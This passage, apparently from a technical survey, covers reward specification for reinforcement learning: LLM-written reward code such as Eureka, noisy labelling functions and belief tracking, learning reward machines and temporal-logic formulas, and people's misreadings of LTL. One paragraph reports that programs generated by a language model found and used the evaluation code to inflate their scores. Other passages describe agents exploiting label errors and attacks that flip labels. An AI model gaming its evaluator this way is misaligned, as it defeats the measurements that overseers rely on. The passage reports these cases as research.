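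Donnelly and colleagues tested this in a grid where one tile shows a number N from 1 to 10. The agent must then visit two other tiles in order and a third one N times. The agent learned the task for every N. Counting reward automata, which add counters to reward machines, failed for N above 3 because the researchers had defined their transitions only up to 3. Within that range, the automata learned faster when they used counterfactual experience, which the new method lacks.

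The main advantage over hand-built automata is therefore that the specification is easier to write. For a task such as "go to C if you saw fewer than M letters, otherwise go to D", a reward machine or a counting automaton needs a number of branches proportional to M, whereas the program stays the same length. The learning problem does not get smaller, because the agent's state still includes the current count. If the count has no limit, the set of monitor states can be infinite, and tabular learning is no longer guaranteed to converge. Donnelly and colleagues leave open which questions about such specifications are decidable.

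### Language models that write reward code

A designer can also skip the specification language and have a language model write the reward function as ordinary code. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, developed the best-known version, a loop with four steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the environment's variables. It writes 16 reward functions in Python, each of which also reports its individual terms.
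2. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each function that runs without errors.
3. A fitness score, such as forward speed or the rate of successful handovers, measures each policy.
4. GPT-4 receives the best function, with a summary of how its terms and the fitness score changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches of five rounds each, giving 400 candidate reward functions per task. In one task, a robot hand has to turn an object. The first reward function added the distance between the fingertips and the object, which rewarded the hand for staying away. A revision replaced this term with one that is largest when the fingertips touch the object.

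On 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by the tasks' expert designers, by an average of 52% on a normalised scale. Performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6% when GPT-4 received only the fitness score, without the summary of individual reward terms. The training settings favoured the experts, because the benchmark's designers had tuned them using the experts' rewards. But Eureka selected its rewards using the same score that was later used to compare them with the experts' rewards.

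Newer work has improved the search for reward code. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model three roles: inventing new rewards, stabilising the best one and combining good ones. It also keeps the five best rewards from all rounds, whereas Eureka revises only the best one from the latest round. Using Qwen3-Max on six tasks, R2E averaged 2.49 and Eureka 1.46, on a scale where a sparse reward scores 0 and the expert reward scores 1. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists other extensions, including one that refines reward code without training a new policy in every round.

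### The specification moves to the score

Eureka takes the fitness score as given and searches for the reward whose policy scores highest, so it cannot correct a mistake in the score. If the score for the boat race were the number of targets hit, Eureka would favor rewards that train the boat to circle, and a longer search would make it more likely to find one.

Ma and colleagues measured such a gap between score and human preference. They taught a simulated humanoid to run, once with the usual loop and once with a person's written comments in place of the score. Twenty people unfamiliar with the project then compared videos of the two. A large majority preferred the agent trained with comments, which had a safer and more stable gait, although it ran a bit more slowly and its reward had the lower score.

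In a related kind of program search, described in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote programs for a cloud-scheduling task. Some of them searched the running process for the evaluation code and used it to pick the best answer. Genuine solutions reached about 0.01, while the programs that used the evaluation code exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. A reward function has less opportunity to exploit its evaluator this way if it runs in a sandbox without access to it.

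When the score is sound, it can expose a bad reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies a grid task in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated reward function gave 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, walking forever would be worth 0.02/0.01 = 2, while reaching the goal gives at most 1.

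Wang and colleagues detect this pattern by comparing the reward with the success rate after a short training run, and then ask the model for a revision. Success on this task was 58% with a single attempt, 98% with revisions and 100% with a hand-written reward. Much of the gain may come from the prompt, since giving the model a fixed list of common mistakes and the raw results led to 88% success. When they gave single attempts the same guidance, they found no statistically reliable benefit from revision in any of six comparisons across three models and two tasks. The success rate came from the environment, which detects when the agent has reached the goal.

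Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, try to design rewards without a score supplied by the user. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives only a description of the robot and a goal such as "open the cabinet door". A language model writes three evaluation programs, which vote on the best reward in each round. Over ten runs on each of five tasks, LEARN-Opt's best result was comparable to or better than Eureka's, but the average run of both systems did worse than the simulator's default reward on every task. A user therefore has to run the system several times and pick the best result. The model's own scores were good enough to guide the search within each run, but Cardenoso and Caarls picked the best run using scores they had written themselves.

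### Reward code or a specification language

A reward function in Python specifies an exact calculation, but it does not define success. For example, one of Eureka's functions for turning an object adds 0.5 times a rotation term and 0.3 times a distance term, and subtracts 0.2 times a speed penalty. No value of the sum marks the task as done, and what the agent learns also depends on the discount factor and the environment. By contrast, a SPECTRL program classifies every run as a success or a failure, regardless of the learning algorithm. Reward code is better at expressing matters of degree, such as smooth motion or low energy use, which a yes-or-no classification cannot express.

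The difference also affects what can be checked. Anyone with a recorded run can replay it through a SPECTRL monitor to find out whether it succeeded. Automatic checks of reward code mostly establish that the code runs and uses the environment's variables correctly. The function that rewarded forward steps could pass such checks, and its fault appeared only after training.

Reward code is easier to write than a SPECTRL specification because a language model can generate it from only a sentence about the task and a description of the environment. A SPECTRL designer has to define the tests and choose subgoals that an agent can learn to reach. Language models can also write formal specifications, which narrows this advantage.

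The two approaches can be combined. A language model could write the reward code that makes the task learnable, and the fitness score could be the fraction of test runs that satisfy a short specification. A reward for walking in circles would then score badly, and the designer would have to review the one-line coffee program instead of every generated function. If that line were wrong, the loop would optimise for the wrong task.

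## Labelling functions: connecting symbols to the world

A correct formula for the coffee task can still fail if its test for "coffee" is wrong, because the formula constrains only the trace, which the labelling function produces. A policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.81 produces an accepted sequence of labels 81% of the time, but it may not deliver coffee that often if the labels are wrong.

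Most research avoids having to infer labels from raw observations. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen et al., 2025) points out that nearly all deep-learning methods that use formal languages compute labels with hand-written code that reads the simulator's internal state. ARM-FM uses GPT-4o to write this code instead. Its function for "has key" checks which object the simulator lists as carried, so it is never wrong. A robot with a camera has no such list and must infer the label from pixels.

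A labelling function with access to the internal state can still be wrong. In one task from Creus Castanyer and colleagues, the agent must open two locked doors to reach a goal room. The generated function for "entered the goal room" returns true whenever the agent's column number is below 5, which is correct only if the goal room lies at the left edge of the map.

### How one error spreads

The automaton for the coffee task moves from "no coffee" to "has coffee" on the label c and never moves back. If c is reported by mistake, the agent goes to the office without coffee, and when it arrives the automaton still moves to "delivered" and the agent receives its reward of 1. A false d ends the run in "failed" although nothing broke. A missed c does less harm, because the agent can wait at the machine until the label appears, but a missed d lets a run in which something broke count as a success.

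Small error rates add up over a run. If a detector wrongly reports coffee in 1% of steps, the probability of at least one false report in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. To reduce this to 5%, the detector must err in only about 0.05% of steps. A trained agent that reaches the machine in five steps has a risk of only 5%, because a false c after the real pickup changes nothing. An untrained agent that wanders for all 100 steps has a 63% risk.

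*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon et al., 2026) measured this effect in GeoGrid, an 8-by-8 grid with a triangle and a circle in each of three colours. Five propositions record the colour and shape of the object in the agent's cell. In one task, the agent must visit all six objects in a fixed order of colours. Flipping each label at random with probability 0.5% left the reward machine in a wrong state in 15% of episodes. This rose to 46% of episodes at a flip probability of 2%, and 75% at 5%.

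Accuracy is a misleading measure of label quality when an event is rare. Parac and colleagues used a vision-language model to label GeoGrid images, and it answered "is the agent on a circle?" correctly 99.4% of the time. But the agent is on a circle in only 4.3% of images, and about one in nine of the model's "yes" answers was wrong.

The machine's design also affects how long a labelling error lasts. ARM-FM's machine for a key-and-door task returns to its first state when the agent no longer has the key, so the effect of a false "has key" label usually lasts only until the next correct one. A designer can add such a transition when the proposition describes a lasting condition, such as carrying a key, but not when it describes a passing event.

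### Tracking an uncertain state

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of estimating the reward machine's state from unreliable labels, and *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends the comparison. Their running example is a robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but cannot reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. It has only an estimated probability that each cell contains gold.

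**Thresholding** treats a label as true if its probability is at least 0.5 and runs the machine as usual. It assumes that the likelier answer is always right. One pyrite cell has an estimated 0.6 probability of containing gold, so the robot digs there, wrongly records that it has gold, and heads for the depot.

**Independent belief updating** updates a probability for each machine state at every step, assuming that the labels at different steps are independent. If the robot digs in a cell that has a 0.3 probability of containing gold, its belief that it has gold rises to 0.3. A second dig in the same cell raises it to 0.51, and a tenth to 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. But the cell either contains gold or does not, so the belief should stay at 0.3 however often the robot digs.

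This method also cannot correct an earlier mistake. Suppose a robot is 50% sure that it has picked up coffee, and then sees that its gripper is empty. The state machine for the coffee task has no transition from "has coffee" back to "no coffee", so the robot's belief in "has coffee" stays at 50% or more after the update.

**Machine-state prediction** uses a recurrent neural network to turn the whole history of observations and actions into a probability for each machine state, without predicting individual labels. The network can learn that repeated digs in one cell are linked, and it can revise an earlier guess. But it requires training runs marked with the true machine state, and it works only for the machine it was trained on, whereas a label classifier can serve many tasks. Li and colleagues (2024) prove that when the agent observes only part of the environment, this is the only one of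 the three methods that can always recover the correct probabilities. The other two can fail even with ideal models.

In the 2024 experiments, each method led to characteristic behaviour:

| Environment | Thresholding | Independent updating | Machine-state prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining: find gold and deliver it | digs in the pyrite cell and leaves | digs repeatedly in the same cells | digs in several different cells |
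| Traffic light: the car cannot see the light when reversing | reverses through red lights | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen: the robot cannot see from outside which chores remain | goes in and does the chores | wanders around outside | goes in and does the chores |

The thresholding car reverses because the light is red less than half the time, so "no violation" is always the more likely label. In the kitchen, each chore is already done with probability 1/3. A robot that stands outside for ten steps and treats each step as independent reaches a 98% belief that any given chore is done. Thresholding happens to work in the kitchen because 1/3 is below one half.

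An agent using machine-state prediction learned about as quickly as one with true labels in all three environments, and in a fourth where a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour. A recurrent policy without the reward machine made little progress in any of them. In the pillar task, all three methods learned good policies. Li and colleagues think this is because the car could drive closer to a pillar until it was clear whether the car had reached it.

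These experiments gave the agents true rewards during training and withheld only the true labels. This setup is easy to arrange in a simulator, but a designer who could compute true rewards for a physical robot would often have the labels too.

### Labels from learned models

Ground-Compose-Reinforce does not use the true rewards. Li and colleagues trained a classifier for the propositions on recorded runs with correct labels, then trained agents only on rewards that a reward machine computed from the classifier's output. In a simulated robot environment with two drawers and three boxes, the recordings were 350 runs in which a person steered the robot and handled at most one box at a time. An agent still learned to pick up all three boxes in a given order, because propositions such as "the red box is lifted" mean the same thing in every task.

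The method also learns from the recordings how close each state is to making a proposition true or false. It combines these values by taking minimums and maximums, as robustness does in signal temporal logic, and uses the result for reward shaping. Without this shaping, the agents learned none of the drawer tasks. A hand-written function labelled the recordings, so the experiment shows that a modest number of labels can be enough, but not that they are easy to obtain outside a simulator.

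RM-VLM replaces the labelled recordings with a pretrained vision-language model, which answers questions about images such as "is the drawer open?". A language model first writes the propositions and the reward machine from a description of the task. The method then tracks a belief over machine states. Unlike independent updating, it also uses how often the vision-language model reports each proposition when it is true and when it is false, and the prior probability of each set of true labels in each machine state.

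At every step, the update goes through every pair of a machine state the agent might be in and a set of labels that might be true. For each pair, it multiplies the current belief in that state, the prior probability of those labels, and the probability that the vision-language model would give the answer it gave if those labels were true. It adds the product to the total for the machine state that those labels would lead to, then rescales the totals so that they sum to 1.

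Parac and colleagues give the example of an agent that must reach a red object in GeoGrid. The model detects true propositions 90% of the time and falsely detects absent ones 5% of the time. If it outputs "red" but no shape, either it missed the shape of a real red object, since every object has one, or the cell is empty and "red" is a false detection. The second is far likelier because 58 of the 64 cells are empty, so the belief that the agent has not reached a red object stays at 94%. If the model outputs both "red" and "circle", the belief that the agent has succeeded rises to 84%. The reward at each step is the change in expected total reward under this belief, so a doubtful label yields only a little reward.

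Parac and colleagues tested the method on four tasks in each of three environments, using Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, to label the images:

- In GeoGrid, success rates were between 95% and 100%.
- In OGBench-Scene, where a simulated robot arm operates a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube, they were between 53% and 98%.
- In MiniWorld-Pickup, where the agent collects balls and boxes in a first-person 3D room, they were between 56% and 93%.

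Baselines that asked the vision-language model to judge the whole task did worse on every task and succeeded less than a quarter of the time on most of them. However, all these runs used propositions, machines and priors written by experts. In a separate test, the language model wrote its own propositions and then a machine equivalent to the expert's in 114 of 120 attempts, so the generated versions would probably do nearly as well on these tasks.

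The vision-language model labelled GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup almost perfectly, and there the tracking method made little difference. OGBench-Scene was much harder. The model was right about whether the window was fully open in only 59% of images, although always answering "no" would have been right in 64%. The success rates there show how much the errors cost:

| Task | Labels taken as true | Independent updating | Full belief update | True labels |
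|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Cube in drawer, open window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

The full update works partly because the model recognises the locks with an accuracy of 97–98%. The reward machine used with the full update has extra states for "unlocked", so a false detection of "drawer open" cannot count while the drawer is locked. The simpler methods used machines without these states, so the table shows the combined benefit of the extra states and the better update. With a different learning algorithm, success on the task of closing and locking both rose from 53% to 92%, while success on both cube tasks fell.

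Language models that write labelling code make errors. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had open-weight models generate machines and code for 1,000 grid tasks, and had another language model judge the results. Larger models were right more often, and Mistral-Small was better at writing machines than labelling code. People also had to correct some of GPT-4o's machines. One did not account for the agent dropping its key, and another rewarded a robot arm so much for grasping an object that the arm did not move it to its target.

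### Errors that training seeks out

A systematic labelling error in a particular place is more dangerous than random errors that occur at the same rate whatever the agent does, because the agent can learn to go to that place. Suppose a classifier labels 143 of the 144 cells in a 12-by-12 office correctly (99.3%) but mistakes a fire extinguisher for the coffee machine. If a real delivery takes eight steps and a trip past the extinguisher takes four, the discounted returns with γ = 0.9 are 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 and 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The optimal policy therefore passes the extinguisher on every run and never fetches coffee, while the reward machine counts every run as a success.

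An agent has an incentive to cause false labels only if its reward depends on them. Li and colleagues (2022) write that the simpler tracking methods tend to exploit errors in their own model, as when a robot digs repeatedly in one cell. But their agents received true rewards, so those failures came from an incorrect record of progress, not from a reward for causing false labels.

Ground-Compose-Reinforce is a better test, because its agents train for millions of steps on rewards they compute themselves. In all seven tasks, the true reward rose along with the agent's own estimate. One of the baselines used the same recordings to train a network that predicts the reward for a whole task directly. In the drawer environment, agents trained on that network's output earned high predicted reward but almost no true reward. Optimisation can therefore exploit a learned model's errors. In this experiment,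 classifiers for simple propositions were much more reliable, perhaps because each was trained on many more examples.

The RM-VLM results provide less evidence about this risk. Most of its agents learned from a fixed set of recorded images, so they could not search for new situations that the vision-language model would mislabel. The added label noise was random by design. Parac and colleagues also chose the best version of each policy by its success in test episodes, which would tend to discard a policy that exploited labelling errors without completing the task. Their agents explored freely in GeoGrid, but the final classifier there was almost perfect.

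Attackers can also cause label errors. Li and colleagues (2025) warn that someone could craft inputs that flip a label, so that the agent wrongly registers a subgoal as complete or a violation as avoided. Parac and colleagues cite Lorenzo Nodari's 2023 study of adversarial attacks on reward-machine agents as evidence that wrong labels can seriously degrade a policy when the agent assumes they are correct.

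Belief tracking gives limited protection against repeated errors. The RM-VLM update assumes that the vision-language model's mistakes at different steps are independent, the same assumption that misled the mining robot. In the GeoGrid example, one false "red" leaves a 94% belief that the agent has not reached a red object. If the agent stays in the same cell and the model makes the same mistake each time, that belief falls below 50% after 11 reports. Testing the labels only on randomly chosen images could miss such a cell, so the test should include the states that the trained policy visits.

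## Learning specifications from experience and demonstrations

Most methods so far start from a hand-written specification, but an agent can sometimes infer the specification instead. In some settings, the agent observes the environment's rewards along with the labels and has to find the automaton that explains the rewards. In others, it has no rewards, only recordings of a person doing the task, and the aim is to find the formula that the person was satisfying.

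### Finding the machine behind the rewards

JIRP, a method that Xu and colleagues published in 2020, learns the reward machine and the policy together. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, build on the same loop:

1. Start with a guess, such as a one-state machine that never pays.
2. Train the agent with the guess as its reward machine, and record the labels and the true rewards.
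3. Store every trace whose rewards differ from the guess's prediction. These are the counterexamples.
4. Find the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards on all counterexamples, restart the policy's training with it, and return to step 2.

Suppose the office pays 1 for a delivery, which ends the episode, and pays nothing once the agent has broken a decoration. The loop could then run as follows, leaving out empty labels:

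| Counterexample | True rewards | Smallest machine that fits all counterexamples so far |
|---|---|---|
| c, o | 0, 1 | One state: every office visit pays 1 |
| o | 0 | Two states: an office visit pays 1 only after coffee |
| c, d, o | 0, 0, 0 | Two states: a decoration also sends the agent back to "no coffee" |
| c, d, c, o | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Three states: "no coffee", "has coffee" and "failed" |

The second counterexample arises almost automatically, because an agent trained on the first machine walks straight to the office. The last two are less certain to arise. If the shortest route crosses no decoration, the agent reaches one only through random exploration, and it has to break decorations to learn to avoid them.

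Step 4 uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that meet a list of logical conditions. For each pair of states and each label, a yes-or-no variable records whether that label moves the machine from one state to the other. Other variables record the machine's state after each prefix of a stored trace, and the reward for each state and label. Each state and label must lead to exactly one next state, and the rewards must match those the agent received. The solver searches for a machine with one state, then two, and so on, stopping at the first size that works. With four label sets, a two-state machine has 256 possible choices of transitions, a three-state machine has 531,441 and a four-state machine has 4.3 billion.

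If the agent keeps exploring, the guesses eventually stop changing, because the loop never returns to a structure it has ruled out and there are finitely many structures up to any given size.

Other methods replace the constraint solver or the way the agent collects traces. Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) treat the problem as a discrete optimisation over machines with a fixed maximum number of states. Gaon and Brafman (2020) use active learning, in which the learner asks what reward a chosen label sequence would produce. The agent can find out only by producing that sequence in the environment, which may take many attempts. Inductive logic programming searches for a short set of logical rules that fits the examples. With eight propositions, a table needs 256 entries, one for each label set, whereas a rule such as "coffee and no decoration" covers many label sets at once.

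Methods that look for the smallest reward machine all scale poorly with the number of states, according to Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023). *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* lets one machine call another. In its crafting game, the machine for a book calls the machines for paper and leather, in either order, and then requires a visit to a crafting table. The agent learns the simple machines first and uses their policies to explore the harder tasks. This approach made learning feasible when a single flat machine was too large to learn.

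### Noisy rewards

Matching every reward exactly fails when rewards vary randomly. Corazza and colleagues describe a mining agent that sells ore at fluctuating prices. If the same labels yield a reward of 0.95 on one run and 1 on the next, no reward machine can produce both. Even when no runs conflict in this way, the solver adds states to explain random variation.

In a stochastic reward machine, each transition gives a reward drawn from a fixed distribution. Two such machines lead to the same optimal policy if their mean rewards agree after every label sequence, so the learner needs only the mean of each distribution. It assumes a known bound on the noise and accepts a machine if every observed reward lies within that bound of the transition's mean. When it finds a counterexample, the learner first tries adjusting the means and solves for a new structure only if that fails.

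The method requires that noise not hide a real difference between average rewards. If one transition gives rewards between 0.1 and 0.2 and another between 0 and 1, the noise bound is 0.5, and a single average of 0.5 fits both, although the true averages are 0.15 and 0.5. Corazza and colleagues believe that this does not happen in most practical problems.

The experiments used the mining task and a farming task, with ten runs each. JIRP ran out of time on both because it kept inferring larger machines. A simpler approach, which replays each counterexample and averages the rewards, learned more slowly on the mining task. On the farming task it got stuck because the agent rarely saw the same trajectory five times. Without noise, all three methods did equally well.

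### Noisy labels

When the labels are unreliable, a counterexample may come from a sensor error. Belief tracking handles such errors when the reward machine is known. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns the machine itself from such labels.

Prob-IRM turns each recorded run into several possible label sequences, sampled according to a sensor's probabilities. Each sequence becomes an example with a penalty. An inductive logic program then finds the reward machine that minimises the sum of the machine's size and the penalties of the examples the machine fails to explain. The program can therefore ignore an unlikely sequence instead of adding a state for it. The agent learns a new machine when the current one predicts the outcomes of recent episodes badly. Prob-IRM assumes that the agent knows for certain whether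 each episode succeeded, failed or remained unfinished.

In the 2024 tests, when only the sensors for the first event were noisy, agents mostly matched those that used a handwritten machine, except mainly in the noisiest settings of the harder tasks. When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the method worked reliably if at least about 75% of detections were correct. At 50%, training did not finish within 24 hours.

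The 2026 version, in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, replaces the table of estimates with a neural network and also solves tasks with continuous movement. Task length limits the method. When 80% of detections were correct, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. If each event survives the sampling with probability 0.8, a sequence of three survives intact 51% of the time and a sequence of five 33%. The solver took under 0.01% of the training time on the coffee task, but 27% on average for four places at this noise level and up to 75% in the worst run.

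With noise on every sensor in the coffee task, the learned machine did better than the handwritten one. The handwritten machine could jump from the start to "delivered" if both sensors fired by mistake. The chance of this error accumulated over an episode, but more slowly with the learned machine.

A learner that tolerates errors may also discard real rules. In a constructed example, a task accepts a visit to either A or B, the penalties for errors sum to 10, and an extra transition adds a penalty of 6. After one visit to each, the penalty for ignoring B is only 5, so the learner keeps a machine that accepts only A. As visits to B accumulate, it switches to a machine that accepts only B. It can alternate between the two forever, though each switch needs exponentially more runs than the last.

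In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) train a symbol detector and an automaton together by gradient descent, using images and rewards but no labelling function. Their agents generally outperformed recurrent networks, most clearly on tasks with things to avoid, where every violation gives an immediate signal. However, they assumed in their experiments that the designer knows how many symbols the task needs.

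### Finding the formula behind the behaviour

Inferring a specification is easiest when somebody labels runs as good or bad. *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cleaning robot that should visit an office and then a waste container. From one good run and one bad run, in which the robot goes to the container first, the algorithm infers the formula F(o ∧ F X c), where o stands for the office and c here stands for the container. The formula gains the clause G ¬w, "never enter the wet area", only after two more bad runs that pass through that area are added.

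Finding the smallest formula that separates good runs from bad ones is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Raha and colleagues build short formulas that each specify an order of events, then join these formulas with "and" and "or". If time runs out, their algorithm can usually still return a correct formula, though it may not be the shortest.

Demonstrations contain only good runs, so they cannot rule out the trivial formula G true ("anything is allowed"). In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) therefore look for short formulas that the demonstrator satisfies much better than an agent acting at random. They measure a violation by the number of time steps one would have to delete to make the formula true, with later steps counting for less. Under G ¬d ("never break a decoration"), a run with one broken decoration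 scores far better than a run with fifty, whereas a yes-or-no test treats them alike.

Bayesian inference makes the same comparison with probabilities. It starts with a prior probability P(φ) for each formula and updates it on the demonstrations D:

P(φ | D) ∝ P(φ) · P(D | φ)

The last factor depends on a model of the demonstrator. A maximum-entropy model assumes as little as possible beyond a tendency to satisfy φ. It starts from some baseline behaviour, such as random movement, and multiplies the probability of every run that satisfies φ by the same constant. If the baseline satisfies φ with probability q and the demonstrator always does, that constant is 1/q, so n demonstrations multiply the evidence for φ by (1/q)ⁿ.

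Suppose a baseline agent delivers coffee in one run out of ten, and breaks a decoration in half of those deliveries. Five clean demonstrations then give the following evidence:

| Formula | q | Evidence relative to "anything is allowed" |
|---|---|---|
| Anything is allowed | 1 | 1 |
| Deliver coffee | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| Deliver coffee without breaking a decoration | 0.05 | 3,200,000 |

The demonstrations make the decoration rule 32 times more probable relative to plain delivery. If its prior is 16 times lower because the formula is longer, it ends up twice as probable. But if the decorations stand in a room that neither the demonstrator nor the baseline agent ever enters, both delivery formulas have q = 0.1, the factor of 32 becomes 1, and the decoration rule remains 16 times less probable. Demonstrations that never come near a decoration cannot show whether decorations matter, however many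 there are.

The preference for specific formulas needs a limit, because "do exactly what one of these five runs did" has the smallest q of all. A prior that favours short formulas provides this limit. The model can also allow for mistakes by the demonstrator. If the demonstrator satisfies a formula in four runs out of five and the baseline satisfies it in one out of five, the evidence is (0.8/0.2)⁴ · (0.2/0.8) = 64, compared with (1/0.2)⁵ = 3,125 when all five runs satisfy it.

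The choice of baseline matters as much as the prior. Suppose the shortest route to the office passes the mail room, and the baseline is a random agent that visits the mail room in a quarter of the runs where it delivers coffee. Five demonstrations then favour "deliver coffee and visit the mail room" over "deliver coffee" by a factor of 1,024, even though the demonstrator was only taking the shortest route. A baseline that also prefers short routes removes this false evidence.

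### Which specifications the data can separate

Several specifications may fit a person's behaviour, even when that behaviour is known perfectly. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, examine how far behaviour alone can narrow the choice. Their method is given the environment's transition probabilities and how likely the expert is to choose each action after each history, but no labels or rewards. If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two histories, the reward machine must be in different states after them. For example, if an expert in a corridor usually turns left before fetching coffee and right afterwards, the machine must be in one state before the coffee and another after it. A constraint solver looks for a machine and a labelling function that separate all such pairs of histories.

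Shehab and colleagues prove that any disagreement between the true machine and a candidate shows up in histories of length S·u² or less, where S is the number of cells and u is the maximum number of machine states. When the two machines run side by side, there are at most S·u² combinations of cell, true state and candidate state, so a longer history must repeat one. Cutting out the loop between the repeats does not change the state in which either machine ends. For a patrol of four rooms on a 16-cell grid, the bound is 16 × 4² = 256 steps, although nine were enough in the experiment.

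In the patrol task, 1,152 candidates fitted the expert when histories were six steps long. At nine steps, 36 remained, and they differed only in the names of states and labels. In a pick-up-and-drop-off task, the number fell from over 150,000 at three steps to 12 at nine, which also differed only in names. The exhaustive method used 414 million pairs of histories in the patrol task. An active version, which queries pairs that split the remaining candidates evenly, needed 292,000 pairs and about half the computing time.

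Some differences between reward machines cannot be learned from demonstrations, however many the learner sees. Two machines are policy-equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour in a given environment. For example, potential-based shaping changes the rewards without changing the optimal policies, so a learner cannot tell from demonstrations of optimal behaviour whether a machine includes it.

Some machines match the intended task only because of the building's layout. If the office can be reached only through the coffee room, a learner that looks for the smallest machine will leave out the coffee step, because "reach the office" fits every possible trace. More runs in that building cannot correct this, but a second door would, since the agent could then reach the office without coffee. Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024) keep the same building and look for short traces that the candidate machine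 would accept but the environment never produces, which they add as negative examples. The designer has to choose how long these traces may be.

More data therefore helps when the decisive event is possible but rare, for example when a decoration stands beside the usual route. If the event cannot happen in the environment, the learner needs a different environment or an answer from a person.

### Errors a learned specification inherits

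A learned specification can reproduce the mistake it was meant to remove. The faulty office reward, for example, gives a reward of 1 for every pickup and 1 for every delivery. An agent that infers a reward machine from it will recover one that rewards pickups. That machine predicts every reward correctly, but the agent still collects coffee forever. Learning from demonstrations avoids the faulty reward but can mistake a demonstrator's habit for a requirement or miss a rule that the demonstrations never tested.

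Kasenberg and Scheutz reply that people can at least understand and correct a formula more easily than a learned reward function. A reader of F(c ∧ F o) can add the missing condition on decorations, and a reader of the pickup machine can see which transition gives too much reward. This works best when the propositions have names that people chose. The symbols that Dewidar and Umili's network learns from images have no such names, so a reader first has to work out what each one detects.

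A missing rule is also harder to spot than a wrong one, so asking about a concrete run may help more than showing the formula. If the five demonstrations leave two leading candidates that differ only on decorations, the system can choose between them by showing a run that fetches coffee, breaks a decoration and reaches the office, and asking whether it should count as a success.

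## Writing specifications: human errors and translation from natural language

Correcting a formula, or writing one from scratch, requires knowing what it means. A mistake in a talk on robot planning led Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) to study how often people misunderstand formulas. The mistake was in the speaker's short introduction to LTL, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed it.

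*Little Tricky Logic* reports a study with four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote questions for one another, and software favoured the questions that caused disagreement. This revealed mistakes that experts might not have thought to test. The later rounds gave the most productive questions to 57 students from the following year, 29 researchers who had met LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants judged whether a trace satisfied a formula, explained formulas in English, and wrote formulas for English sentences. Many questions concerned a panel with red, green and blue lights.

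### Common misreadings

The "until" operator caused much of the trouble. Take R U B, "red until blue", and two traces whose last set repeats forever:

- {R}, {R}, {R} violates the formula, because blue has to come on at some point. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 thought that red could simply stay on forever.
- {R}, {R, B}, {R} satisfies it. Once blue has come on, the formula requires nothing more, so red may stay on. In each of the later rounds, some participants believed that red has to go off when blue comes on.

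Everyday English makes it easy to forget that the "until" operator (U) requires its second condition to eventually hold. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the operator with "no cookie until the homework is done." A parent who says this does not promise that the homework will ever get done, but the formula ¬cookie U homework is true only if it does.

When writing formulas, people most often erred by leaving out G. Someone who wants an office visit after every coffee pickup might write c → F o instead of G(c → F o). Without G, the formula applies only to a pickup at the first step. In the trace {}, {c}, {}, {}, the agent picks up coffee and never goes to the office, but the trace satisfies the formula because c is false at position 0. Any agent that starts away from the coffee machine satisfies the formula, whatever it does.

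Participants also made mistakes when writing "red is on in exactly one state". A typical wrong answer was F(R ∧ X G ¬R), which requires a red state with no red after it but does not restrict earlier states. The trace {R}, {}, {R}, {} satisfies this formula because F can refer to the second red state. A correct version is ¬R U (R ∧ X G ¬R). Twelve students in the second round and three in the fourth made this mistake, as did several researchers.

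### Errors by experts and on finite traces

In a follow-up study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues collected over 3,000 answers from five more groups. Three of these groups answered questions about LTLf, including 24 people recruited through a research symposium on finite-trace logics. The table gives the share of wrong answers in both studies. The questions differed between groups, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

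| Group | People | Explaining a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied logic students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Applied logic students, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| Students on an LTLf course, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| Students on an LTLf course, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| Symposium on finite-trace logics, 2023 | 24 | 20% | 34% |
| Embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 48% | 66% |
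| Embedded-systems students, after it | 24 | 39% | 63% |

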